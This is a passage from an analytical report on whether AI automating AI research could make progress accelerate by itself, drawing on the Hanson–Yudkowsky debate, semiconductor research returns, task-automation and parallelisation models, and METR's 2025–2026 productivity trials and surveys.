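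The effect on the forecast is modest. If AI tools raised researchers' output by 10% on average in those years, the calculated speed-up falls from about 15 to 14.5. Even if they had doubled output, which is far too high an estimate for that period, the speed-up would still be almost 11, above the median that Forethought uses. In the model, the returns to research determine whether progress accelerates afterwards, regardless of the initial speed-up. Halving the initial speed-up makes everything take twice as long and halves the fastest pace.

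The objection would be stronger against a forecast that uses 2026 as its baseline, because AI systems now do much more of the work. A forecaster could avoid counting the feedback twice by comparing future AI labour with the combined labour of people and their AI tools.

Forethought also tests a version in which AI help builds up gradually, at first adding 10% to the usual pace and rising over five years to the full speed-up. Because this version already includes the improvements made along the way, it leaves out the last reduction in r and starts with r at 1.7. It also starts further from the limits of software. The chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one year rises from 17% to 32%, while the chance of fitting three years of progress into one rises only from 56% to 59%.

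Forethought had expected early AI help to make the later acceleration smaller, and suggests that the opposite happened because r was higher and the limits were more distant. If the usual pace already included the initial 10%, this version would count it twice, making the starting pace at most a tenth too high. That error is small compared with the assumed speed-up of 2 to 32 times.

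## If tools have always improved tools, why has progress not accelerated?

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI that improves itself could rapidly outpace the rest of the world. They later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Part of the debate was about why an older loop, in which people use tools to build better tools, had never caused runaway progress in computing.

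### UberTool and Engelbart

People can use one tool to improve another, and such links can form a circle. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that picks a set of tools with short circles and strong links. It uses each improved version to make the next and keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

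The nearest real case he knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect, by which he meant improving people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems (quoted in slides by Nielsen, 2015). He then led a skilled team that built tools partly to help itself build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

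Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, points out that these tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, because most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why anyone who finds the UberTool plan implausible should expect a small team of AIs to succeed with it.

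A single project that lost its funding is weak evidence about the strength of a feedback loop. It is also evidence about whether one team can pull ahead, rather than whether a whole field speeds up. Because Engelbart's ideas spread to everyone, his team might have gained no lead even if those ideas had greatly accelerated computing.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's team could not have pulled ahead. A software team buys its chips and electricity from other companies and takes most of its ideas from outside, and its tools can't speed up work done elsewhere. In his example, a team that creates 1% of the progress it uses can make its own work 50% more productive and gain only 0.5% overall. But Yudkowsky thought that even if Engelbart had made his own chips and generated his own power, the feedback loop of using computers to make computers would have been too weak to sustain itself.

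### The unchanged brain

Yudkowsky illustrates a weak loop with an optimising compiler, which makes the programs it translates run faster. A programmer can run such a compiler on its own code. The compiler then works faster but finds the same optimisations as before, so a second pass gains nothing.

Suppose, however, that a faster compiler has time to find more optimisations. In Yudkowsky's example, the first pass makes it 20% faster than the original, the second 24% and the third 24.8%, approaching a limit of 25%. Each pass adds a fifth as much as the one before, a ratio Yudkowsky calls k. As long as k is below 1, the gains shrink with each pass until they are negligible.

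Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop had a low k because its most important part, the human brain, stayed the same. A word processor helps a writer cut and paste but doesn't help the writer think of good sentences. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing's intellectual labour that goes into using the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would be only 2%. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an imaginary mouse that raises its user's IQ by one point with every click, which would improve the brain that does the inventing.

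He also argued that no software could turn an average user into an Engelbart. His example was the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, which 43 people at Microsoft worked on for over a year with unimpressive results. Those results may reflect the problems of committees more than the limits of the brain.

Taking people out of the loop doesn't by itself make the feedback strong. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that solved problems using rules of thumb and could rewrite those rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion of the war game Traveller without ever having played a human. Yudkowsky considered it perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI built by then. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules.

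Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options. Hanson objected that Lenat had his own plausible explanation, which led him to start Cyc, a long project to give a computer common-sense knowledge. On either account, the program could change itself freely but wasn't good enough at finding useful changes.

### How much do computers help people make better computers?

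Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most sharply over how much computers help their users. Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer gives its user a 10% advantage on various problems, including some in computer design. Hanson asked whether he really believed that modern tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than the tools of 1950 did, even at creating better computer tools.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the gain in intelligence that Engelbart was aiming for. He accepted that computers help far more with some tasks, such as difficult integrals. But he argued that only gains used to make still better tools sustain the feedback loop, and he thought office work contributed little to making such tools. He also doubted that computer science would have been far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, since some programmers still preferred the old text editor Emacs, but neither side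 offered data for its claims.

They were in effect arguing about feedback strength, the percentage by which research speeds up when computers improve by 1%. Converting a productivity gain into a feedback strength also requires knowing how much computers improved. The table assumes a millionfold improvement, which is probably too low for the period since 1950.

| Gain in productivity at making computer tools | Feedback strength |
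|---|---|
| 10% | 0.007 |
| 10-fold | 0.17 |
| 100-fold | 0.33 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.50 |

Hanson could therefore have been right that computers made toolmakers many times more productive, and Yudkowsky right that the loop was weak, because even a hundredfold gain is small compared with the improvement in computers that produced it. Whether 0.33 would be enough to sustain acceleration depends on how quickly good ideas run out, which neither of them estimated.

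### Chips designed on computers

Semiconductors provide much better data. For decades, engineers have used computers to design chips, so better chips have helped produce still better ones. If computing tools could accelerate their own improvement, progress should have accelerated in this industry.

Bloom and colleagues treat the density of transistors on a chip as growing at a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, or doubling about every two years. Over the same period, research effort grew 18-fold, or nearly 7% a year. The increase depends on which companies they count. Their estimates for the whole industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold, and for Intel alone the increase is about 350-fold. In every version, companies needed much more research to keep density doubling at the same pace.

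To measure effort, they added up the research budgets of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, in some cases leaving out all or part of the spending on other products. They then divided the total by the average wage of graduates. They don't mention design software when describing these data, but their method determines how it is counted. If a company spends $1 million of its research budget on software and the wage is $100,000, the software counts as ten researchers. If next year's version costs the same and does twice as much, it still counts as ten, so the improvement appears as higher productivity per researcher.

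Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about equipment in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. The price of equipment may not reflect all its benefits. If so, equipment makers' research also raises chipmakers' measured productivity.

The estimate that matters for the loop is β, the exponent for how much harder improvements become. Bloom and colleagues put it at 0.2 for chips, because research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35%. The other deflators in the appendix don't change this figure. Allowing for some duplication of work lowers it to about 0.15, and using only Intel's research raises it to about 0.4.

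With β at 0.2, a 1% rise in chip density raises the absolute speed of improvement by 0.8%, just short of the 1% needed for steady growth without more researchers. The 0.8% is the net effect of everything that changes as chips get better, including better design software and the exhaustion of easy ideas.

β is much higher for most of the other technologies that Bloom and colleagues studied. It is 3.4 for the American economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn. Chips may have done so well partly because computers help to design computers. But the size of β also depends on the scale used to measure progress, and transistor density naturally grows faster than crop yields.

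An objection in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper also depends on the choice of scale. Doubling density adds far more transistors today than it did in 1970, so it isn't surprising that each doubling takes more researchers, and exponential growth may be the wrong thing to expect. This is a fair challenge to the claim that ideas are "getting harder to find". On Bloom and colleagues' figures, density rose about 3.4-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added roughly 190,000 times as much density in a year as one in 1971. But a constant number of researchers could not have kept the percentage growth rate steady, let alone raised it.

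### Why steady growth needed more people

The law of motion shows what the chip loop would have done without more people. If duplication is ignored, it reads:

growth of density = research effort × density^(−0.2)

For growth to stay at 35% a year, research effort had to grow by 0.2 × 35%, or 7% a year, and it roughly did. The table shows what would have happened, for feedback loops of different strengths, if growth had started at the same rate but effort had stayed at its 1971 level.

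| Rise in the speed of improvement when density rises by 1% | Annual growth after 43 years | Total rise in density |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 16-fold |
| 0.8%, as estimated for chips | 9% | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 35% | 3.4-million-fold |
| 1.05% | 141% | More than a trillionfold |

Feedback at the estimated strength produces a thousandfold gain, compared with a 16-fold gain from a loop with no net feedback. Growth still slows, and by the end density takes about eight years to double instead of two. The industry avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers and buying more equipment.

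The density record alone is also consistent with constant research effort and a feedback loop with a strength of exactly 1. We can tell that the loop was weaker only because research effort increased 18-fold.

### What one better tool does to growth

A single new tool can speed up progress a great deal, but only for a time. Suppose a new program doubles what every chip researcher can do, and no other new tool follows. Growth in chip density jumps from 35% to 70% a year. Researchers then work through the available ideas faster, so further improvements become harder sooner. Growth falls back to the rate that the rising number of researchers can sustain.

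The table compares this with AI software, using the earlier example in which efficiency grows by 70% a year, the number of researchers grows by 50%, and r is 1.4. The gains are relative to a world without the tool, and both cases ignore duplicated work.

| Years after the tool arrives | Growth in chip density | Gain in chip density | Growth in AI software efficiency | Gain in AI software efficiency |
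|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | None | 140% | None |
| 2 | 62% | 1.8-fold | 86% | 2.0-fold |
| 5 | 54% | 3.6-fold | 73% | 2.5-fold |
| 10 | 47% | 7.7-fold | 70% | 2.6-fold |
| 20 | 40% | 17-fold | 70% | 2.6-fold |
| Long run | 35% | 32-fold | 70% | 2.6-fold |

In both cases the field stays ahead of where it would have been, but the extra growth fades. The chip industry ends up ten years ahead and AI software about 17 months ahead. In AI software, most of the extra growth is gone within two years. The boost fades faster in AI because the number of researchers grows faster there, so a one-time doubling soon matters less.

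A framework such as PyTorch could have made researchers much more productive without permanently raising the growth rate. A steady stream of new tools would keep growth at a higher but constant rate, because each boost would replace one that was fading. For the growth rate to keep rising, tools would have to arrive ever faster or bring ever larger gains.

The fading also makes recent data hard to interpret, because a burst of progress after a new tool could, in its first year or two, look just like the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

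### How far past loops can guide forecasts

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a technical report (Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*), which asks how much further improvement a mind gets when it puts its improvements back into making itself better. He borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces through fission. He then describes three possibilities for AI:

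- If k is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one, perhaps because progress takes exponentially more computing power.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- If k is far above 1, an AI improves itself very quickly, at first by rewriting its software and getting access to more computers.

In support of the third possibility, he points out that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent. This is a good reason not to treat the weakness of past loops as a limit on future ones. But it doesn't show that the new loop would be strong enough, and Yudkowsky says nobody has a good grasp of how hard a general AI is to improve.

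The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how misleading a record of weak feedback loops can be. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Before the last step, Fermi correctly predicted that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes, even though k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced in the next generation, was only 1.0006.

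Fermi knew the reaction would not level off again because he understood how neutrons and uranium behave. An observer who knew only the earlier readings would have expected another plateau. Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the reactor as an argument by analogy, and the two cases clearly differ in that no one has a comparable theory of how AI research improves AI.

Many innovations have let people deliberately improve something they previously had to take as given. Hanson had already asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to the mind "recursive". In Hanson's view, all these innovations increased the possibilities for growth, but hardly any changed its rate.

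In the law of motion, an AI that replaces researchers differs from a design program only in the strength of its feedback. Hanson's history is a reason to expect most new feedback loops not to change the growth rate, but he allows that up to three past loops did.

The chip data lend some support to both sides. Computers helped to make better computers, but this feedback was too weak to produce self-sustaining acceleration. However, a β of 0.2 implies an r of about 5 for chips, so if research effort had grown in proportion to density, instead of by 7% a year, density growth would have accelerated sharply.

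The true value is probably lower, because the measure of research effort misses improvements in equipment and software. Chip research also needs factories and physical experiments, which better chips don't automatically provide. The data can't show how far computers could have replaced the researchers, because computers never replaced them between 1971 and 2014.

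## Would full automation continue the past pattern or break it?

Computers helped chip engineers for decades without replacing them. But AI systems may eventually replace AI researchers, which would change what the historical estimates can predict. The change could be gradual. If AI takes over research one task at a time, progress could follow an ordinary trend until no task needs a person, or it could start to accelerate by itself before then.

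### Three views of the feedback loop

Some writers think AI is already improving itself. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler argues that thousands of AI tools are taking over routine work, and that researchers increasingly connect these tools into automated workflows. He contrasts this with the older idea of a single AI that rewrites itself. Thomas Woodside opens *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* by claiming that recursive self-improvement "is already here", and objects to talk of preparing for the day it "kicks in".

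Drexler and Woodside both see continuity in how AI improves AI, but neither regards AI as just one more tool or expects the results to stay ordinary. Drexler expects AI to automate research tasks comprehensively and is uncertain only about when. He writes that removing one bottleneck brings a small gain, but removing all of them "would mean a revolution". Woodside thinks slow human participants currently prevent a sudden takeoff, and that their gradual departure "could very well feel sudden".

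Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe a more sceptical version in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They say some observers see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software, comparable to replacing machine code with modern programming languages, or paper with digital spreadsheets. The report doesn't name these observers or attribute the view to anyone at the workshop. The participants with strong opinions mostly expected either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that preparation should start now.

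The comparison with spreadsheets fits some uses of AI better than others. A spreadsheet does arithmetic that a person has specified, but AI companies also use language models for work that used to require human judgement, such as filtering training data and grading answers on a massive scale. One participant at the workshop had used AI tools to make about a thousand practice environments for training future models.

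In 1964, I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, gave the classic argument for a break with the past. He argued that a machine smarter than any human could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended his own version in the dispute about Engelbart, arguing that earlier tools left the human brain unchanged, while an AI could improve the mind that does the inventing.

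In the law of motion, this is a claim about where research input comes from. Once AI does the research, better software adds research labour, even though it doesn't produce more graduates. Good's "unquestionably" is still too strong, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, an explosion need not follow if the difficulty of finding ideas rises quickly enough or something else limits the loop.

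Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loop is gradually getting stronger and may cross a threshold. For example, they say that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how strong the feedback is, so AI could meet it while people still do part of the work.

A commenter on *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* describes a possible gradual transition in which AI makes a few of the improvements, then 60%, 90%, 98% and 99.5%, and finally all of them. Another commenter, who half accepts the case for a sudden takeoff, says the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects a slower one, but still with faster-than-exponential growth, as over the long run of human history. The same commenter argues that early examples of AI helping AI research are just as expected if the takeoff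 is sudden. If so, such examples can't settle the dispute.

### The task model

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest form of an automation process that is more than 200 years old and earlier relied on electricity, combustion engines and semiconductors. In their model, which follows a standard way of describing gradual automation, production requires many tasks, and capital replaces labour in more and more of them. The tasks complement each other, so a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

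The tasks that people still do therefore limit overall growth. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Aghion and colleagues relate this to Baumol's "cost disease". As machines make some tasks cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to tasks whose productivity hardly rises. A summary on BBVA OpenMind presents their model as a way to reconcile AI with constant long-run growth.

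The history of AI research fits this description fairly well. Compilers took over writing machine instructions, and automatic differentiation took over deriving gradients, while people continued to choose which ideas to test.

The gains from automating a task can also take a long time to arrive. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies a task model to important sectors of the American economy. Its preliminary figures suggest that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that starts out only as productive as the person it replaces is about a third more productive than a person after ten years, and more than four times as productive after fifty.

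### A worked example

The following example is this report's own. A research project consists of 100 tasks, each of which takes a person the same amount of time. Every task is necessary. AI does its share instantly, and people do the rest. If AI does a share f of the tasks, then

speed of research = 1 / (1 − f)

Suppose that each year AI takes over a tenth of the tasks that people still do.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Years needed | Speed of research |
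|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 7 | 2 times |
| 90% | 22 | 10 times |
| 99% | 44 | 100 times |
| 100% | Unclear | No longer limited by people |

Each year people have 90% of the previous year's work left, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11% a year. AI takes over ten tasks in the first year and only about four in the tenth, but the percentage gain stays the same until one task remains, after 44 years. When AI takes over that last task, the formula divides by zero because people no longer limit the speed of research. Something outside the example must then limit it.

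The table also illustrates why Jones says that accelerating economic growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies speed by ten, as much as going from 0% to 90% does.

In this example, a headcount estimate would include the gain from automation without showing it separately. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that software efficiency grows by 70% a year and the number of researchers by 50%. The headcount estimate of r is 1.4. Automation adds about 10.5% a year in logarithmic terms, so research input grows by 60.5% and the true r is 1.16. Both growth rates stay constant for 44 years, so the data contain no sign that anything is about to change.

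Once AI has automated the last research task, research input depends on how much AI labour the available chips can supply. If a 1% improvement in software provides 1% more AI labour, and the exponents in the law of motion stay the same, an r of 1.16 implies that progress accelerates. In this case, full automation would break the past pattern of growth in research input without changing how research input affects progress.

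The steady trend depends on AI taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. If it instead took over two of the original 100 tasks every year, research would speed up by 2% in the first year, 4% in a year that began with 50 tasks left, and 25% in a year that began with ten left. Observers would then see the acceleration coming. The example gives no reason to expect one pattern over the other, as the remaining tasks are probably harder, but the AI working on them is also better.

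The example also assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. If it partly can, and AI does an unlimited amount of its own tasks, the formula becomes

speed of research = (1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−e))

where e, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is at least 0 and less than 1. At e = 0.5, automating 50, 90 and 99% of tasks speeds up research 4, 100 and 10,000 times, and the yearly gain is about 23%. The trend is steeper but just as steady.

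### Waiting for experiments, and new work for people

Even if AI's own work took no time, training runs would. Suppose that a fifth of each project's original time was spent waiting for experiments, that AI can't shorten this wait, and that AI takes over the other work as before. Automating 50, 90 and 99% of that other work then makes research only 1.7, 3.6 and 4.8 times as fast. Growth in research speed falls from about 9% in the first year to 0.4% a year by the time AI does 99% of the work. Automating the last task raises research speed from 4.8 to 5 times the original, a gain of 4%. If the wait is long enough, this last step to full automation could have almost no noticeable effect on research speed.

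Toner and colleagues name this kind of limit after Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science that speeding up some parts of a system has less and less effect on the whole, because the other parts take up more of the total time. In their version, work that AI can't do, such as devising a new research programme or operating data centres, limits the speedup, and people stay closely involved.

More efficient software and smaller experiments could shorten the wait in the example over time. It is uncertain by how much, because the evidence on whether labour can replace compute is inconclusive. If the wait shrank by 10% a year, the original 11% trend would resume.

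Another reply is that the list of tasks may grow. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers repeatedly find that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Suppose one such task is added to the original 100 each year. AI still automates a tenth of the remaining human tasks annually, but the number left never falls below ten, because at that point AI automates one task a year and one new task is added. The speed of research then levels off at ten times the original.

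New tasks play a similar role in some economic models. BBVA OpenMind describes one in which new work for people exactly offsets the automation of old work. This result requires new tasks to keep arriving, whereas Aghion and colleagues explain steady growth without them.

New tasks will keep people in AI research only if AI can't do them when they first appear. A system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would remove this obstacle to full automation. The expanding pie of research tasks is therefore best understood as a reason why full automation might never arrive, and it doesn't show what would happen if it did. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether human researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones.

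### How many AI researchers can work at once?

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a lab may be unable to use all the AI researchers it can run. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output by doing everything twice, but repeating a discovery adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if a lab can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

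Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, since they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. But under the usual law of motion, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, even if many of them duplicate each other's work.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps people or AI systems divide and coordinate research. Effective research input is the smaller of the resources a lab has and the resources it can use productively at the same time. Experiments impose one limit because some steps must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. Coordination is another limit, since a million AI researchers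 are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything another copy knows, without years of education, and Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain. But identical copies share their biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He also expects later training methods could make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

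The effect on the condition for acceleration follows from some simple algebra, which is this report's own. Suppose that 1% better software supplies 1% more AI researchers, but raises the number that a lab can use at once by only p per cent. If p is below 1, coordination eventually becomes the tighter limit, and research input grows in proportion to A^p. Progress then accelerates only if

r × p > 1

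With r at 1.4, progress accelerates only if p exceeds about 0.71. Acceleration is slower than in the standard model if p is between 0.71 and 1, and the standard result holds if p is 1 or more. Growth is steady if p is at the 0.71 threshold and slows down if p is below it. Trammell describes similar cases: the usual explosion, a slower one, and faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating.

He thinks a shortage of researchers usually limited past progress more than a shortage of ways to use them. If he is right, p had little effect on past growth, and we could learn little about p even from perfect historical data on AI. An estimate of the returns to research could then be accurate for the past and still give the wrong forecast.

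Trammell proposes measuring the effect by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. Researchers could see the group size at which additional agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination software raises it.

### When partial automation is enough

The examples so far treat AI research as a field on its own. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, automation strengthens both the technological loop between research fields and the economic loop that pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

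An invented example with two fields, AI software and chip design, shows how partial automation could be enough to accelerate growth. In each field, a 1% improvement raises the speed of improvement by 0.8%. Steady growth requires 1%, so with fixed outside inputs each field would slow down on its own. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either field also raises the speed of improvement in the other by 0.3%. When both improve by 1%, each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates in both.

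Growth can accelerate even if one link is weaker than the other. Each field falls 0.2 short of steady growth, so growth accelerates if the product of the two links exceeds 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Links of 0.4 and 0.15 are enough because their product is 0.06, but links of 0.4 and 0.05 give only 0.02. So even if software has a strong effect on chip design, growth may not accelerate if better chips hardly help software research.

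In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, growth becomes infinite in six years if software research is fully automated and other fields are only partly automated. Their general condition allows for acceleration with less automation, but the simulation doesn't show that partly automating AI research is enough.

They also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI automates tasks fast enough. The 100-task example gives some idea of how fast that is. Research speeds up by 11% a year if AI automates a tenth of the remaining tasks annually, by 25% if it automates a fifth, and by 100% if it automates half. The fraction has to keep rising for this growth to accelerate before the last task is automated.

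The economic loop can work even without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe how more capable models could bring in more revenue, which would pay for the compute to train still more capable models. They add that this can happen within a single company even if the wider economy hardly changes. This acceleration would not count as self-sustaining under the definition that holds compute fixed, but it could still make AI progress much faster.

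### A threshold that may be hard to see

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, which plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's k:

reproduction number = (possible gain × share realised) / added difficulty

The possible gain is how much a more capable model could raise research productivity. The share realised is how much of that gain survives testing, review and integration into the next model. The added difficulty is how much harder improvements become as capability rises. If these three combine to a value above 1, a small gain in capability leads to larger gains in later rounds of development, while below 1 its effect dies away.

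Suppose that one more unit of capability could raise research productivity by 30%, that half of this gain survives the lab's process of checking and adopting the model's work, and that the same unit makes further improvements 20% harder. The reproduction number is then 15/20, or 0.75. If the lab gets better at checking and adopting the work, so that 80% of the gain survives, the number rises to 1.2, and the lab crosses the threshold of 1 without a better model. Burtsev stresses that the threshold need not fall at any particular level of capability, and that people may still take part in the research when the lab crosses it.

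In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether feedback is self-sustaining. In the example with a reproduction number of 1.2, suppose that capability rises by one unit a year and that an improvement takes six months to help with further research. Burtsev's equations imply that the effect of a small extra gain would then take about 19 years to double. More research effort would shorten this, but not below about two years unless the lab also shortened the six-month delay.

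Even if no lab could cross the threshold alone, labs can cross it together if they learn enough from each other's improvements. This fits Hanson's view, in the dispute about Engelbart, that tools improve mainly through a large community. A field could then accelerate without any single lab getting far ahead.

The acceleration may not last. In Burtsev's model, it ends if the remaining ideas within an approach become hard enough to find. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a part AI can improve and half from a part it can't. Making the first part ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises it only 1.98-fold. Progress on the first part could therefore accelerate sharply while overall efficiency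 less than doubled.

### Which kinds of break remain possible?

Full automation would break the past pattern in one way, even if it arrived gradually. Once AI can do every task, a lab can expand its research without hiring anyone, so an estimate of returns based on the number of human researchers no longer predicts progress. Companies might still employ researchers for a while because of regulation or slow adoption, and headcount would then be misleading. Forecasters would need to know the returns to all research inputs, including AI labour.

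A sudden jump in speed is also possible. In the 100-task example, just before AI takes over the last task, the people doing it limit research to 100 times its original speed. Automating that task would raise the speed tenfold if the next limit, such as compute or coordination, is 1,000 times the original speed, but only by a fifth if it is 120 times. Measurements of human researchers' productivity don't show how close that next limit is.

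Self-sustaining acceleration could begin before full automation, at the same time, or never. Of the three kinds of change, it matters most for the forecasts and is the easiest to miss at first. The history of steady growth is not strong evidence against it, because the 100-task example also produces steady growth right up to the end.

A structural break is a change in the relation between research input and progress that makes earlier estimates of the returns wrong. If AI takes over research gradually, the relation may drift instead, so that estimates made when AI does half the work differ from those made when it does 90%. Limits on parallel work would lower the returns, while AI systems that find ideas people overlook would raise them. A gradual transition would give analysts time to measure the returns again.

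These new measurements could still mislead if the last tasks differ from the earlier ones. Toner and colleagues report that some people who expect slow progress think AI is automating work that is unusually easy to specify and check, so fast progress on it would only bring research to the next obstacle sooner. People who expect fast progress can also explain away evidence against their view. For example, they may blame AI models' struggles with a mouse and keyboard on the software around the models, and expect rapid improvement once someone fixes it.

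Toner and colleagues propose tracking AI's progress through four levels of research work: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. They warn that evidence of progress at the highest levels may appear only shortly before full automation.

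## How strong has the feedback from AI models been in 2025 and 2026?

AI models seem to have helped AI researchers much more in 2026 than in early 2025, but estimates of the gain range from almost nothing to fourfold. The lowest estimates come from randomised trials of 2025 tools on ordinary programming, and the highest from people judging their own productivity. Even a fourfold gain implies that the feedback is only a little over half as strong as it would need to be for progress to accelerate by itself, although it is probably getting stronger.

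Researchers call this gain "uplift", the number of times as much a person achieves with AI as without it.

### Randomised trials

The most careful measurements come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, in which 16 programmers did 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

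Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and those in machine learning a cut of 38%.

Because the programmers described each task before the coin toss, they couldn't look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. But the setting was hard for AI because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the programmers knew them very well. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail in the same setting.

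METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. With AI, the returning programmers therefore worked about 1.2 times as fast, and the new recruits about 1.04 times as fast.

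METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed much of the work AI helps with most. Some participants also did other work while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

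Once a tool becomes popular, researchers soon lack a good comparison group, and this already seems to be happening with AI agents. Programmers' refusals to work without AI suggest that they valued it more than they had a few months earlier, but don't show how much more they achieved with it.

### What technical workers report

Surveys don't require people willing to work without AI, but they rely on respondents' judgement. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked separately about speed and value, because AI can make people faster at work that hardly matters. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may gain little from it.

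The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. The medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, for three questions about the value of their work. These included how long it would have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need as a replacement. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

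These figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also be unusual, since METR got replies from only about 2% of the people it emailed.

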